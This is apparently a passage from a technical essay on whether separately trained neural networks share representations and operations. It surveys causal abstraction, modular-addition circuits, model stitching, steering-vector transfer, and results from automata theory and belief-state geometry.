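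Causal abstraction can test a similar requirement in networks, because researchers can set a network's internal states and compare the effects with those in an algorithm. An algorithm here is a diagram of variables in which each depends on earlier ones. In one test case from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a network receives four items and decides whether the questions "Does the first equal the second?" and "Does the third equal the fourth?" have the same answer. The proposed algorithm answers each question and then compares the answers.

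Only the left pair matches in the input (cat, cat, dog, cow), and only the right pair matches in (hen, fox, pig, pig), so the correct answer to both is "no". An interchange intervention on the left verdict has five steps.

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the states $h$ and $h'$ of one layer.
2. Apply an alignment map $\varphi$ to both states. In the standard version $\varphi$ is a rotation, chosen so that a certain group of the new coordinates should hold the left verdict.
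3. Replace that group of coordinates in $\varphi(h)$ with the same group from $\varphi(h')$.
4. Apply $\varphi^{-1}$ to return to the network's own units, put the result in place of $h$, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

After the swap, the algorithm has two mismatched pairs. The verdicts agree, so it answers "yes". Neither input produces this answer by itself, so the network can give it only by combining information from both. Researchers train the map on many such swaps, then report how often the network and algorithm agree on new ones. When the map was a rotation, this accuracy was high in the first layers of the test network and much lower in the third.

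The same procedure can compare two systems. If both pass the test for the same algorithm, the algorithm's variables can serve as the common space $Z$, and changing a variable has matching effects in both systems.

### Networks that add

Small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, are the best understood case. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It places each number $a$ on several circles, at $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$ for a few frequencies $k$, and combines two numbers with the identity

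$$\cos k(a+b)=\cos ka\cos kb-\sin ka\sin kb$$

and its counterpart for the sine. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos k(a+b-c)$, which is highest at the correct sum. Removing the frequencies that the network relied on destroyed its accuracy, but removing the others did not. Chughtai and colleagues extended this account to other groups, where matrices take the place of rotations.

Zhong and colleagues then found a second way to add, which they describe in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Both methods begin with the same circles. The Clock, which is the method Nanda and colleagues found, multiplies coordinates of the two numbers. The Pizza averages the two points instead, which usually gives a point inside the circle:

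$$\tfrac12\left(\cos ka+\cos kb,\ \sin ka+\sin kb\right)=\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The direction of this point contains half the angle of the sum, and the next layer doubles it. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the final score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos k(a+b-c).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and it weakens the signal when they lie on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face used earlier, ten and four are exactly opposite, so their average is the centre and the method gives no answer. The networks add modulo an odd number such as 59, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. At the lowest frequency, the first factor for two numbers 29 apart is only 0.03. At twice that frequency,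 it is almost 1, so several frequencies together can cover every pair.

The two kinds of network therefore represent numbers in the same way but operate on them differently. Raising $a$ by one and lowering $b$ by one can distinguish them. This leaves the sum and a Clock network's scores unchanged, but the size of a Pizza network's scores changes with the gap between the numbers. Which method a network learns seems to depend on its architecture. The Clock needs multiplication, which transformers can perform by varying their attention weights, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which common non-linear units compute easily. Small transformers whose attention weights are held constant learn the Pizza.

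*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number below 15. If they are 2 and 1, for example, the number must be 11. The number 59 is prime and can't be split into factors this way, but individual neurons behave almost as if it could. A neuron with frequency 15 has peaks 59/15, or about 3.93, apart, so a strong response narrows the sum down to roughly every fourth number. Groups of neurons with other frequencies narrow it down differently, and adding the contributions of all the groups leaves one answer.

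The paper finds this pattern in both Clock and Pizza networks. It also shows that renumbering the inputs makes Pizza neurons look the same as those of simpler networks. For a neuron with frequency 15, counting the inputs in steps of four merges its many peaks into a single wave, because 15 × 4 is 60, which equals 1 modulo 59.

Whether the networks share an operation thus depends on how much detail the claim covers. The commuting condition holds for both kinds if $Z$ contains only the two numbers and their sum, but it fails if $Z$ must also contain the intermediate steps, because the Pizza's average has no counterpart in the Clock. The hypothesis needs to specify this level of detail in advance, or its defenders can always switch to a coarser description. At the coarsest level, any two networks that give the right answers share the operation of adding, whatever their internal states.

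### Fixed points in recurrent networks

A recurrent network's operation is the update it repeatedly applies to its state. In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics Across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of recurrent networks, with several architectures, on three simple tasks. In one task, three input channels each carry an occasional positive or negative pulse, and the network has to report the sign of the latest pulse on each channel.

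To describe what a network does, the researchers looked for its fixed points, the states that an update leaves unchanged. Networks that learned the pulse task had eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube, with one for each combination of three signs. A new pulse moved the state from one corner to another. The geometry of the states, as compared by measures such as CKA, varied considerably with the architecture. However, the number of fixed points, the transitions between them and the behaviour of the state close to them were often the same across all architectures.

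A loose version of the commuting condition predicts part of this agreement. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the update rules of two networks under the same input, and suppose a one-to-one map $f$ satisfies $f(T_A(s))=T_B(f(s))$ for every state $s$. If $s$ is a fixed point of the first network, then $T_A(s)=s$, so $T_B(f(s))=f(s)$ and $f(s)$ is a fixed point of the second. This holds even if $f$ stretches and bends the space, so operations can carry over where a comparison of distances gives a low score. But agreement on fixed points does not guarantee that such a map exists, because the networks could move between those points along different paths.

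The task also explains some of the agreement, since any network that remembers three signs needs at least eight distinguishable states that last. But a network could store each memory as a cycle of states instead of a fixed point, so the shared use of fixed points goes beyond what the task requires. This result is stronger evidence for a shared way of solving a problem than for a shared basis.

### One content, several representations

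Whether an operation carries over can be tested within a single language model, because the same operation, such as finding an opposite, can apply to words in different languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to decompose the model's activity into features. Some of the features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Together these activated features for largeness, and separate features for the language of the prompt determined which word the model produced.

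The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they left the operation unchanged and replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model produced the word for "cold" in each language. The operation and the word it applies to are therefore partly separable, and neither is tied to a language. However, the model processes all three languages with the same weights, and training rewards it for reusing them. Two separately trained models have no such reason to use the same features.

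A later Anthropic experiment limits even this claim about a single model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction in a layer's state space to every word in the vocabulary. Let $J$ be the average effect of a small change in that layer on the model's final state, and let $u_t$ be the weights that turn the final state into a score for word $t$. The word's direction is

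$$v_t=J^{\mathsf T}u_t.$$

Moving the state in this direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the state's coordinates along the two directions and leave everything else unchanged.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, describes an experiment that swapped Spanish for French in Claude's internal state. Claude read a Spanish passage that did not name its language. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named García Márquez before the swap and Victor Hugo afterwards. When asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish both times.

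The model thus seems to hold "this is Spanish" in at least two forms. The swap changes the form available for answering questions but not the form that guides the writing. This is a problem for the hypothesis as formulated, which assigns one state $a_c$ to each content $c$. An alignment map might match the form that supports answers and miss the form that guides the writing. A researcher who tested only the first would then wrongly conclude that everything the model does with the content carries over. The hypothesis can accommodate this by treating the two forms as separate coordinates, but then it needs more coordinates than there are contents.

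Other swaps suggest that several operations can use the same form. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But in the systematic test, swaps of ordinary strength gave the appropriate answer in only 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Some failures may come from the method, since the lens averages over many contexts and misses content that no single word expresses.

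### Family trees and stitched models

Baek, Li and Tegmark, in *Investigating Representation Universality*, looked for a common structure in how networks represent the relation "is a descendant of". They first trained small networks to learn it on a tree with 15 members. The networks arranged the members as a cone embedding, in which a person's descendants lie inside a cone of fixed shape with its tip at that person. In the plane, for example, B could count as a descendant of A whenever B lies below A and within 45 degrees of the vertical line through A. The networks formed these cones from all nine random starting points.

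The researchers then gave five language models short descriptions of invented families, followed by questions about who was related to whom. They trained a separate probe for each model to find a cone-like subspace in its states. To test whether the models used this subspace, they replaced activity in one run with activity from a run on another family (activation patching), and the answers changed accordingly. So the subspace has a causal role in all five models. But because the probes were separate and each was trained to find cones, the result does not establish that the five subspaces match. The researchers claim only that their evidence might support universality.

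In their second experiment, Baek and colleagues used model stitching, which joins one model's early layers to another's later layers through a learned map, as Lenc and Vedaldi did with image networks. This tests operations as well as states, because the second model's layers have to continue the computation from the first model's states. The models came from the OPT, Pythia, Mistral and LLaMA families. Some stitched pairs worked almost as well as the original models, and pairs with similar architectures generally worked better.

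Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, give figures for pairs of models from the same family. Each map from one model's states to the other's has a linear part and a fixed offset, and they trained it to reproduce the receiving model's states, not to predict text. The table shows the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

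| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller first, then larger | Larger first, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched GPT-2 that begins with the smaller model predicts text about as well as the smaller model alone, so the larger model's later layers can evidently work with translated states. The stitched Gemma that begins with the smaller model does much worse. Its loss is 0.76 higher than the smaller model's alone, so on average it assigns the correct token less than half as much probability. A poor score could result from incompatible operations or just an inaccurate map, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

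### Moving a steering vector between models

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's state to change its behaviour, for example to make it write in another language. Suppose a linear map fitted on ordinary text translates the vector into a second model's state space. If adding the translated vector changes the second model's behaviour in the expected way, part of the commuting condition holds for that change.

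Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose an explanation that comes close to the claim of a shared basis. They suppose that a universal set of features exists and that each model stores a projection of it, $P_S$ for the source model and $P_T$ for the target. If both models use the same features with the same strengths, the linear part of the map between them is

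$$A=P_T^{\mathsf T}\left(P_S^{\mathsf T}\right)^{+},$$

where the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse. The map lifts a state into the universal space and projects it down into the target. It cannot restore whatever the source's projection discarded, so small models should transfer some features badly. In line with the proposal, Bello and colleagues steered the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with vectors from the 2-billion one. Their hypothesis covers only models with the same tokenizer and training data.

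The map can come from the models' weights instead of their internal states. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map on the output weights for each token and used it to carry steering vectors from two smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one. In most cases the carried vectors had similar effects to the originals. Transfer was uneven when Chen and colleagues moved vectors between the two Gemma models to change the language of a reply. Some languages transferred almost fully and others hardly at all.

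The results for models from different families are mixed. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained non-linear maps between three small and mid-sized models. In every pair, the translated state of a question was closest to the target's own state for the same question in 45% to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance. He then inserted the translated states into the target as it generated text. In one pair, the output resembled the correct question in 23% of trials, compared with none when he inserted the state of a different question. In the other two pairs, both with Mistral-7B as the target, the output never resembled the correct question. The states matched equally well in all three pairs, so a match did not guarantee that an inserted state would have the expected effect on the output. But he ran only 30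 trials per pair and used a single method of insertion, so the two failures may be due more to the experiment's design than to Mistral.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the transfer of reading and changing a concept. The two need different rules. If the matrix $M_{A\to B}$ translates states from $A$ to $B$, a steering vector $\delta$ becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ gives a score, and its score on a translated state of $B$ is

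$$w\cdot(M_{B\to A}\,h_B)=(M_{B\to A}^{\mathsf T}\,w)\cdot h_B,$$

so the carried probe is $M_{B\to A}^{\mathsf T}\,w$. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families. A carried probe kept 81% to 91% of the performance above chance of the target's own probe, while a carried steering vector kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector. The probe did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Under the criteria that they had fixed beforehand, however, nine of the 12 were inconclusive, and they describe the difference as a tendency.

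Even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept was not the best for changing it. When used as steering vectors, the most accurate probes for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between the average states for true and false answers. A probe that transfers well between systems is therefore weak evidence that an operation will also transfer.

Part of the loss in transfer may come from the maps. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) examined 110 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that the text used to fit the map mattered more than the choice of models. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, a carried direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones achieved 16% of the improvement given by the target's own direction on ARC, a set of science questions, and 77%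 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding unlabelled examples of questions with candidate answers raised these figures to 88% and 98%. A carried sentiment probe improved from 82% accuracy to 90%, about the same as the target's own. These tools only read states, but the study's one steering direction, which makes a model decline requests, showed the same pattern. Its effect rose from 54% to 102% of that of the target's own direction. Random directions had almost no effect.

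The explanation is that a linear map is reliable only in the directions along which its training data vary. For a tool $\delta$, Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much of it the data cover:

$$c=\frac{\lVert\delta S\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad S=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}X,$$

where $X$ holds the source model's centred states and $\lambda$ limits the size of the map's entries. Suppose a model has two units and the fitting data vary only in the first. Then $S$ keeps the first coordinate almost unchanged and sets the second to zero, so a tool pointing along (0.6, 0.8) has a coverage of about 0.6. The map has no information about the rest. Earlier failures may have the same cause, including a 2026 experiment by Syed in which carried directions changed behaviour no more than random ones. It may also explain some of the loss that Sadeghi and Becker found, since they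 fitted their maps on neutral text and these were less accurate for the texts that expressed the concepts.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested the commuting condition more directly, using the word directions of the Jacobian lens. A small push $\delta$ in model $A$ changes the score of word $t$ by about $v_t^A\cdot\delta$. If a rotation $R$ translates the push into model $B$, it changes the word's score there by about $v_t^B\cdot R\delta$. The two changes agree for every push exactly when $R$ maps $v_t^A$ to the projection of $v_t^B$ onto the range of $R$. For each of 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words.

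They judged each carried direction by its side effects, because a push towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". At middle depth, the effects of a direction carried by rotation on about 2,500 other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the effects of the target model's own direction. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words gave zero. Pushes towards the same word therefore have fairly similar side effects in different language models, and a rotation captures most of this similarity.

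The agreement was weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. Directions carried from one model to the other shifted the output the right way in all 437 pairs, but the effect was only 20% to 23% as large as that of the receiving model's own directions. About two thirds of the effect on a class of object also extended to closely related classes. Vision models trained without labels, such as DINOv2, showed no more agreement than networks with random layers, even though they arrange images much as language models arrange the captions. This suggests similar geometry with different operations, but the directions depend partly on an output layer for naming objects, which the researchers had to attach because these models have none.

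### The triviality objection

A match between a system and an algorithm is informative only if most systems would not match that algorithm. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that everything implements every computation of a certain kind.

1. A physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its physical states to computational states makes it pass through the right computational states in the right order.
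2. An ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings constantly affect it.
3. A computational state may correspond to any collection of physical states, however miscellaneous.
4. Therefore the rock implements any sequence of states. For the sequence A, B, A, B, call its first and third physical states "A" and its second and fourth "B".

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) by rejecting the first premise. He argued that a rock implements a computation only if it would also have moved to the state the computation prescribes had it been in a different state or received a different input. Putnam's mapping doesn't meet this condition because it covers only what actually happened.

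Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough, because a rock fitted with a clock and a dial could still implement any simple automaton that takes no input. Most computations have states with several components, such as the cells of a computer's memory. Chalmers also required each component to correspond to a distinct part of the physical system, and the parts to affect one another as the computation specifies.

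Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that Putnam's objection still applies to interchange interventions if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function, even though these interventions test what a network does in circumstances that would not otherwise arise. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, and that in every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it. Finally, the network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly for all the swaps that an interchange intervention can perform.

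The map achieves this by carrying out the algorithm itself. Every input produces a distinct state, so the map can identify the input from the state and set its coordinates to the values the algorithm would compute. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which the reverse map can send to any state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

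The problem also arises in experiments, even without the fifth assumption. With a non-linear map, an untrained network matched an algorithm for the four-item task in more than 80% of swaps. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Non-linear maps reached 100% agreement with an algorithm for this task in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to full agreement only in the trained model.

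Neither of Chalmers's requirements blocks the theorem. The network meets the first because it gives the right answers under intervention. The second, that each variable correspond to its own set of units, is not imposed, because the map may mix all the units of a layer before dividing them into parts. Restoring this requirement would also exclude most of what networks appear to store, since they usually spread content over many units.

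### Restrictions that give the claim content

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps or rotations, which the theorem does not cover. But this restriction is an assumption about how systems store content, and it could be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly strict. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them non-linearly. According to the paper, no variable with a causal role in large pretrained language models was known to require a non-linear map, although some features need several linear dimensions.

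Murphy and Brostow give a reason to prefer rotations that is independent of how well rotations fit. Most language models rescale the state to a standard length before each layer uses it. Re-expressing the states with a matrix $M$ that stretches some directions more than others would change the result of this rescaling, and no linear adjustment of the next layer could undo the change for every state. Only a rotation, with or without uniform scaling, preserves the model's function. The angles between directions are therefore a real property of such a model. This argument does not explain why two models should have similar angles, and it need not hold for brains.

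Restricting the family of maps is not enough if researchers fit the map to the same result it is meant to explain. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Researchers can require a map to predict swaps it was not trained on, using both new inputs and new combinations of old ones. As with similarity scores, they can also subtract the agreement found for untrained networks or shuffled pairs, so the 100% agreement in random language models would no longer count as evidence.

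A stricter standard is to fit the map without using the operation at all. The experiments that carried steering vectors between systems with maps fitted on neutral text meet this standard, because the fitting data did not include the vectors' effects in the target. They are therefore better evidence than a high score from a map trained on interventions. But adding a vector to a state is much simpler than finding an opposite or adding two numbers, and none of these experiments tested whether a map that carries the simple operation also carries the complex ones.

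## Why shared states might be expected

The strongest argument that separately built systems should have matching states starts from their behaviour. Suppose two systems respond identically to every possible sequence of inputs. If two input histories call for different responses at some later point, they must leave each system in different states. A system is minimal if it makes no further distinctions, so that histories calling for the same later responses always leave it in the same state. If both systems are minimal, they distinguish exactly the same histories, so their states correspond one to one.

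### Minimal machines

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a version of this argument for finite automata in the late 1950s. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time and gives a yes-or-no output depending on its current state. Two histories $x$ and $y$ are equivalent if no continuation $z$ would ever lead to different outputs:

$$x\sim y\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{out}(xz)=\text{out}(yz)\ \text{ for every } z .$$

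According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can produce a given behaviour exactly when the input histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state per class, and any two smallest automata differ only in the names of their states.

The proof starts from the fact that two histories leading to the same state have the same future, so histories from different classes can't lead to the same state. If inputs can reach every state and no two states have the same future, there must be exactly one state per class. Let $f$ match the state of automaton $A$ after each history with the state of automaton $B$ after the same history. One more symbol moves both automata to their states for the longer history, which also match. In the earlier notation, $f(T_A(s))=T_B(f(s))$, so $f$ preserves the operations as well as matching the states.

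For example, suppose a clock has a button that adds an hour and a light that is on only at twelve o'clock. This clock needs twelve states. A second clock counts from 0 to 23 and lights up at 0 and 12. Nobody could tell the two apart from outside, but the second also records whether it is morning or afternoon, which never affects the light, so it is not minimal. Its 24 states cannot be matched one-to-one with the first clock's twelve.

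The histories fix the map $f$, so an investigator cannot hide a computation in it. But the theorem guarantees only a one-to-one map. Two minimal systems may have no linear map between them, like the two clocks described earlier that stored the hour at different angles.

In the 1960s, the engineer Rudolf Kalman proved a stronger result for linear systems. At time $t$, such a system has a state $x_t$, an input $u_t$ and an output $y_t$, with

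$$x_{t+1}=Fx_t+Gu_t,\qquad y_t=Hx_t .$$

It is minimal if inputs can steer it from rest to every state and any two states eventually produce different outputs under the same inputs. If two minimal systems turn the same inputs into the same outputs, exactly one invertible matrix $M$ translates between them:

$$x'=Mx,\qquad F'=MFM^{-1},\qquad G'=MG,\qquad H'=HM^{-1}.$$

Two minimal systems of this kind that behave identically must therefore share a subspace as well as operations. Their behaviour also determines the number of dimensions.

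### Position and velocity

Take an object that moves along a line, and let its position be the output. One system stores its position and velocity, $(p,v)$. Another stores its position and its next position, $(p,q)$. A push $u$ changes the velocity by $u$, so the two update rules are

$$(p,v)\to(p+v,\ v+u),\qquad (p,q)\to(q,\ 2q-p+u).$$

The map $M(p,v)=(p,\,p+v)$ translates states of the first system into states of the second. It takes $(3,2)$ to $(3,5)$. After one step without a push, the first system is at $(5,2)$ and the second is at $(5,7)$, which $M$ also matches. The table continues the sequence with a push of 1 in the second step. Its last column includes an extra number that the second system stores but never uses.

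| Step | Position and velocity | Position and next position | The same, with an unused number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2) | (3, 5) | (3, 5, 1) |
| 1 | (5, 2) | (5, 7) | (5, 7, 2) |
| 2, with a push of 1 | (7, 3) | (7, 10) | (7, 10, 4) |
| 3 | (10, 3) | (10, 13) | (10, 13, 8) |

Both two-number systems are minimal. From rest at (0, 0), a push of 3 followed by a push of −1 brings the first system to (3, 2), and other pairs of pushes can bring it to every other state. Two successive positions determine the velocity, so no two states have the same future.

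An outside observer could work out that two numbers are enough. After a single push of 1 from rest, the positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The observer can arrange these in overlapping rows: (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4). Each row after the second is twice the previous row minus the one before that, so only two rows are independent. In Kalman's theory, the number of independent rows is the dimension of every minimal system with that behaviour. That number need not be small, since richer behaviour can require any number of dimensions.

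The map $M$ changes both the axes and the distances. The states (0, 0) and (1, 0) of the first system are 1 apart, but $M$ maps them to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are 1.41 apart. Measures that allow only for rotation and uniform scaling, such as CKA and the Procrustes distance, can therefore show a mismatch between two systems that behave identically and store only useful information.

The unused number breaks the guarantee. If the first system also has a third number, but one that stays at 1 forever, the two systems are the same size and still behave identically. But no invertible linear map carries one update into the other, because such a map preserves growth rates and only one system has a direction that doubles at every step. After 20 steps the doubling number exceeds a million, so it also dominates any measure that weights directions by their variance. If the unused numbers stay constant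 in both systems, there are infinitely many translations instead of one, because a map can multiply the third number by any nonzero constant and still match the updates.

An investigator who knew which number was unused could drop it and recover $M$, and a map from the 24-state clock could ignore the difference between morning and afternoon. The cognitive universality hypothesis allows this because its maps into the common space $Z$ can discard information. Two systems with exactly the same behaviour always have such a space, made up of the classes of states with the same future behaviour. This space describes everything in a minimal system, but may describe only a small part of a system with redundant states.

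### States that predict the future

A language model outputs probabilities instead of a fixed response, but the same reasoning applies. Two histories are equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. In computational mechanics, the study of the structure that optimal prediction requires, each class of equivalent histories is called a causal state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts how reinforcement learning researchers arrived at much the same idea by defining states through what they predict.

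In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use a simple source to explain what a predictor has to keep track of. The source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the second possibility is half as likely as the first. The observer should now assign probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the next digit will be 0.

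The observer's probabilities for the stages are called the belief state, $\eta$. If $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities that the source emits the symbol $x$ while moving from one stage to another, the update after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief state can contain more information than a prediction of the next digit. After "0, 1", the observer knows that a random digit comes next. After "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second.

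Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the output of another three-stage source, whose possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Using linear regression, they found nearly the same fractal on a plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. They also tested a source that emits two random digits, then a third that depends on whether the first two match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2=0.95$) much better than distances between next-digit predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The network thus kept distinctions that its training did not directly reward, since training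 scored only next-digit predictions.

Unlike the Myhill-Nerode theorem, the theory also gives a reason to expect a particular geometry. The probability of any future is a weighted sum of the entries of $\eta$, so if one belief state lies halfway between two others, its predictions lie halfway between theirs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds that histories with nearby predictive vectors must lead to similar predictions. A system that stored the belief states in scrambled order could be just as accurate, but a linear readout could not recover the probabilities as simply.

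Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested whether this geometry depends on the architecture. They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on several sources. One source would need infinitely many hidden stages in an ordinary model of this kind, but a more general linear model describes it with a few numbers, using the mathematics of a single quantum bit (the networks ran on ordinary computers). They fitted a separate linear map, with an offset, from each network's states to the geometry of the smallest model. The maps recovered the angles between belief states almost exactly for transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with $R^2$ of at least 0.99, but fitted poorly for networks with random weights.

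This is one of the clearest cases of a shared low-dimensional space, since each network has its own map into the same $Z$. But all the networks learned from the same source, and the researchers knew which geometry to look for. The maps also leave out whatever else the networks store. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that architecture can also have an effect, because the attention mechanism modifies the ideal belief updates.

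In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to six open language models that had not been trained specifically on such sources. They prompted the models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 artificial sources. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the source and model.

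The original experiments tested where belief states lie but not whether the network performs the updates, as the researchers acknowledge in a LessWrong post also titled *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Balcells and colleagues later changed the models' states at the last ten positions to those for different beliefs. In the later layers, this shifted the predictions towards those the new beliefs implied, while inserting a random belief did not produce the target predictions. They caution that they selected sources with little randomness and distinctive geometry. It is still unclear whether the additional information in the belief state affects predictions beyond the next symbol.

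Good performance can require an agent to distinguish some histories, even if its predictions are imperfect. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on whether certain observations will follow certain actions. Suppose an event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet the same way after both. If it always bets on the event, it wins 75% of the time after the first history, which is the best possible rate. After the second it wins only 25% of the time, when betting against the event would have won 75%. Its success rate is then two thirds below the best possible after the second history, and the average shortfall across the two is one third. Randomising the bets gives the same average. An agent with a smaller average shortfall must therefore distinguish at least some such histories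 in its memory.

Nayebi proves that the memories of two agents can be converted into each other by an invertible recoding if the agents face the same tests, their shortfall goes to zero, and neither memory makes distinctions beyond those the confident bets require. In the accompanying LessWrong post, *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi predicts that robots competent at the same tasks as people will necessarily have internal representations isomorphic to ours. The theorem supports this only if both people and robots discard everything the tasks do not test, and a person who remembers a song while loading a dishwasher has not done so.

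### When equal outputs fix a layer

For many trained networks, equal outputs determine the last internal layer up to a linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for models that assign probabilities to possible outputs $y$ by

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the state, a vector of $M$ numbers, that the network computes from the input $x$, and $g(y)$ is a vector for each output $y$. Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, where $y$ is the next token.

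Suppose a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs $a$ and $b$ is then also the same. Taking logarithms removes the exponentials and the denominators cancel, leaving

$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x)=\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x).$$

Now choose $M$ pairs of outputs and collect the difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. The equations become $L^{\mathsf T}f(x)=L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

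$$f'(x)=\left(L'^{\mathsf T}\right)^{-1}L^{\mathsf T}f(x),$$

and since the matrices do not depend on $x$, one linear map translates the states for every input.

The requirement that the matrices be invertible is called the diversity condition, and it has the same role as Kalman's requirement that different states produce different outputs. A classifier with only two classes has one difference vector, so if $f(x)$ has two numbers, the part of $f(x)$ at right angles to that vector never affects the output and can be anything. If $f(x)$ has $M$ numbers, the model needs at least $M+1$ possible outputs. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens for a state of around a thousand numbers, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 numbers in its last layer has too few.

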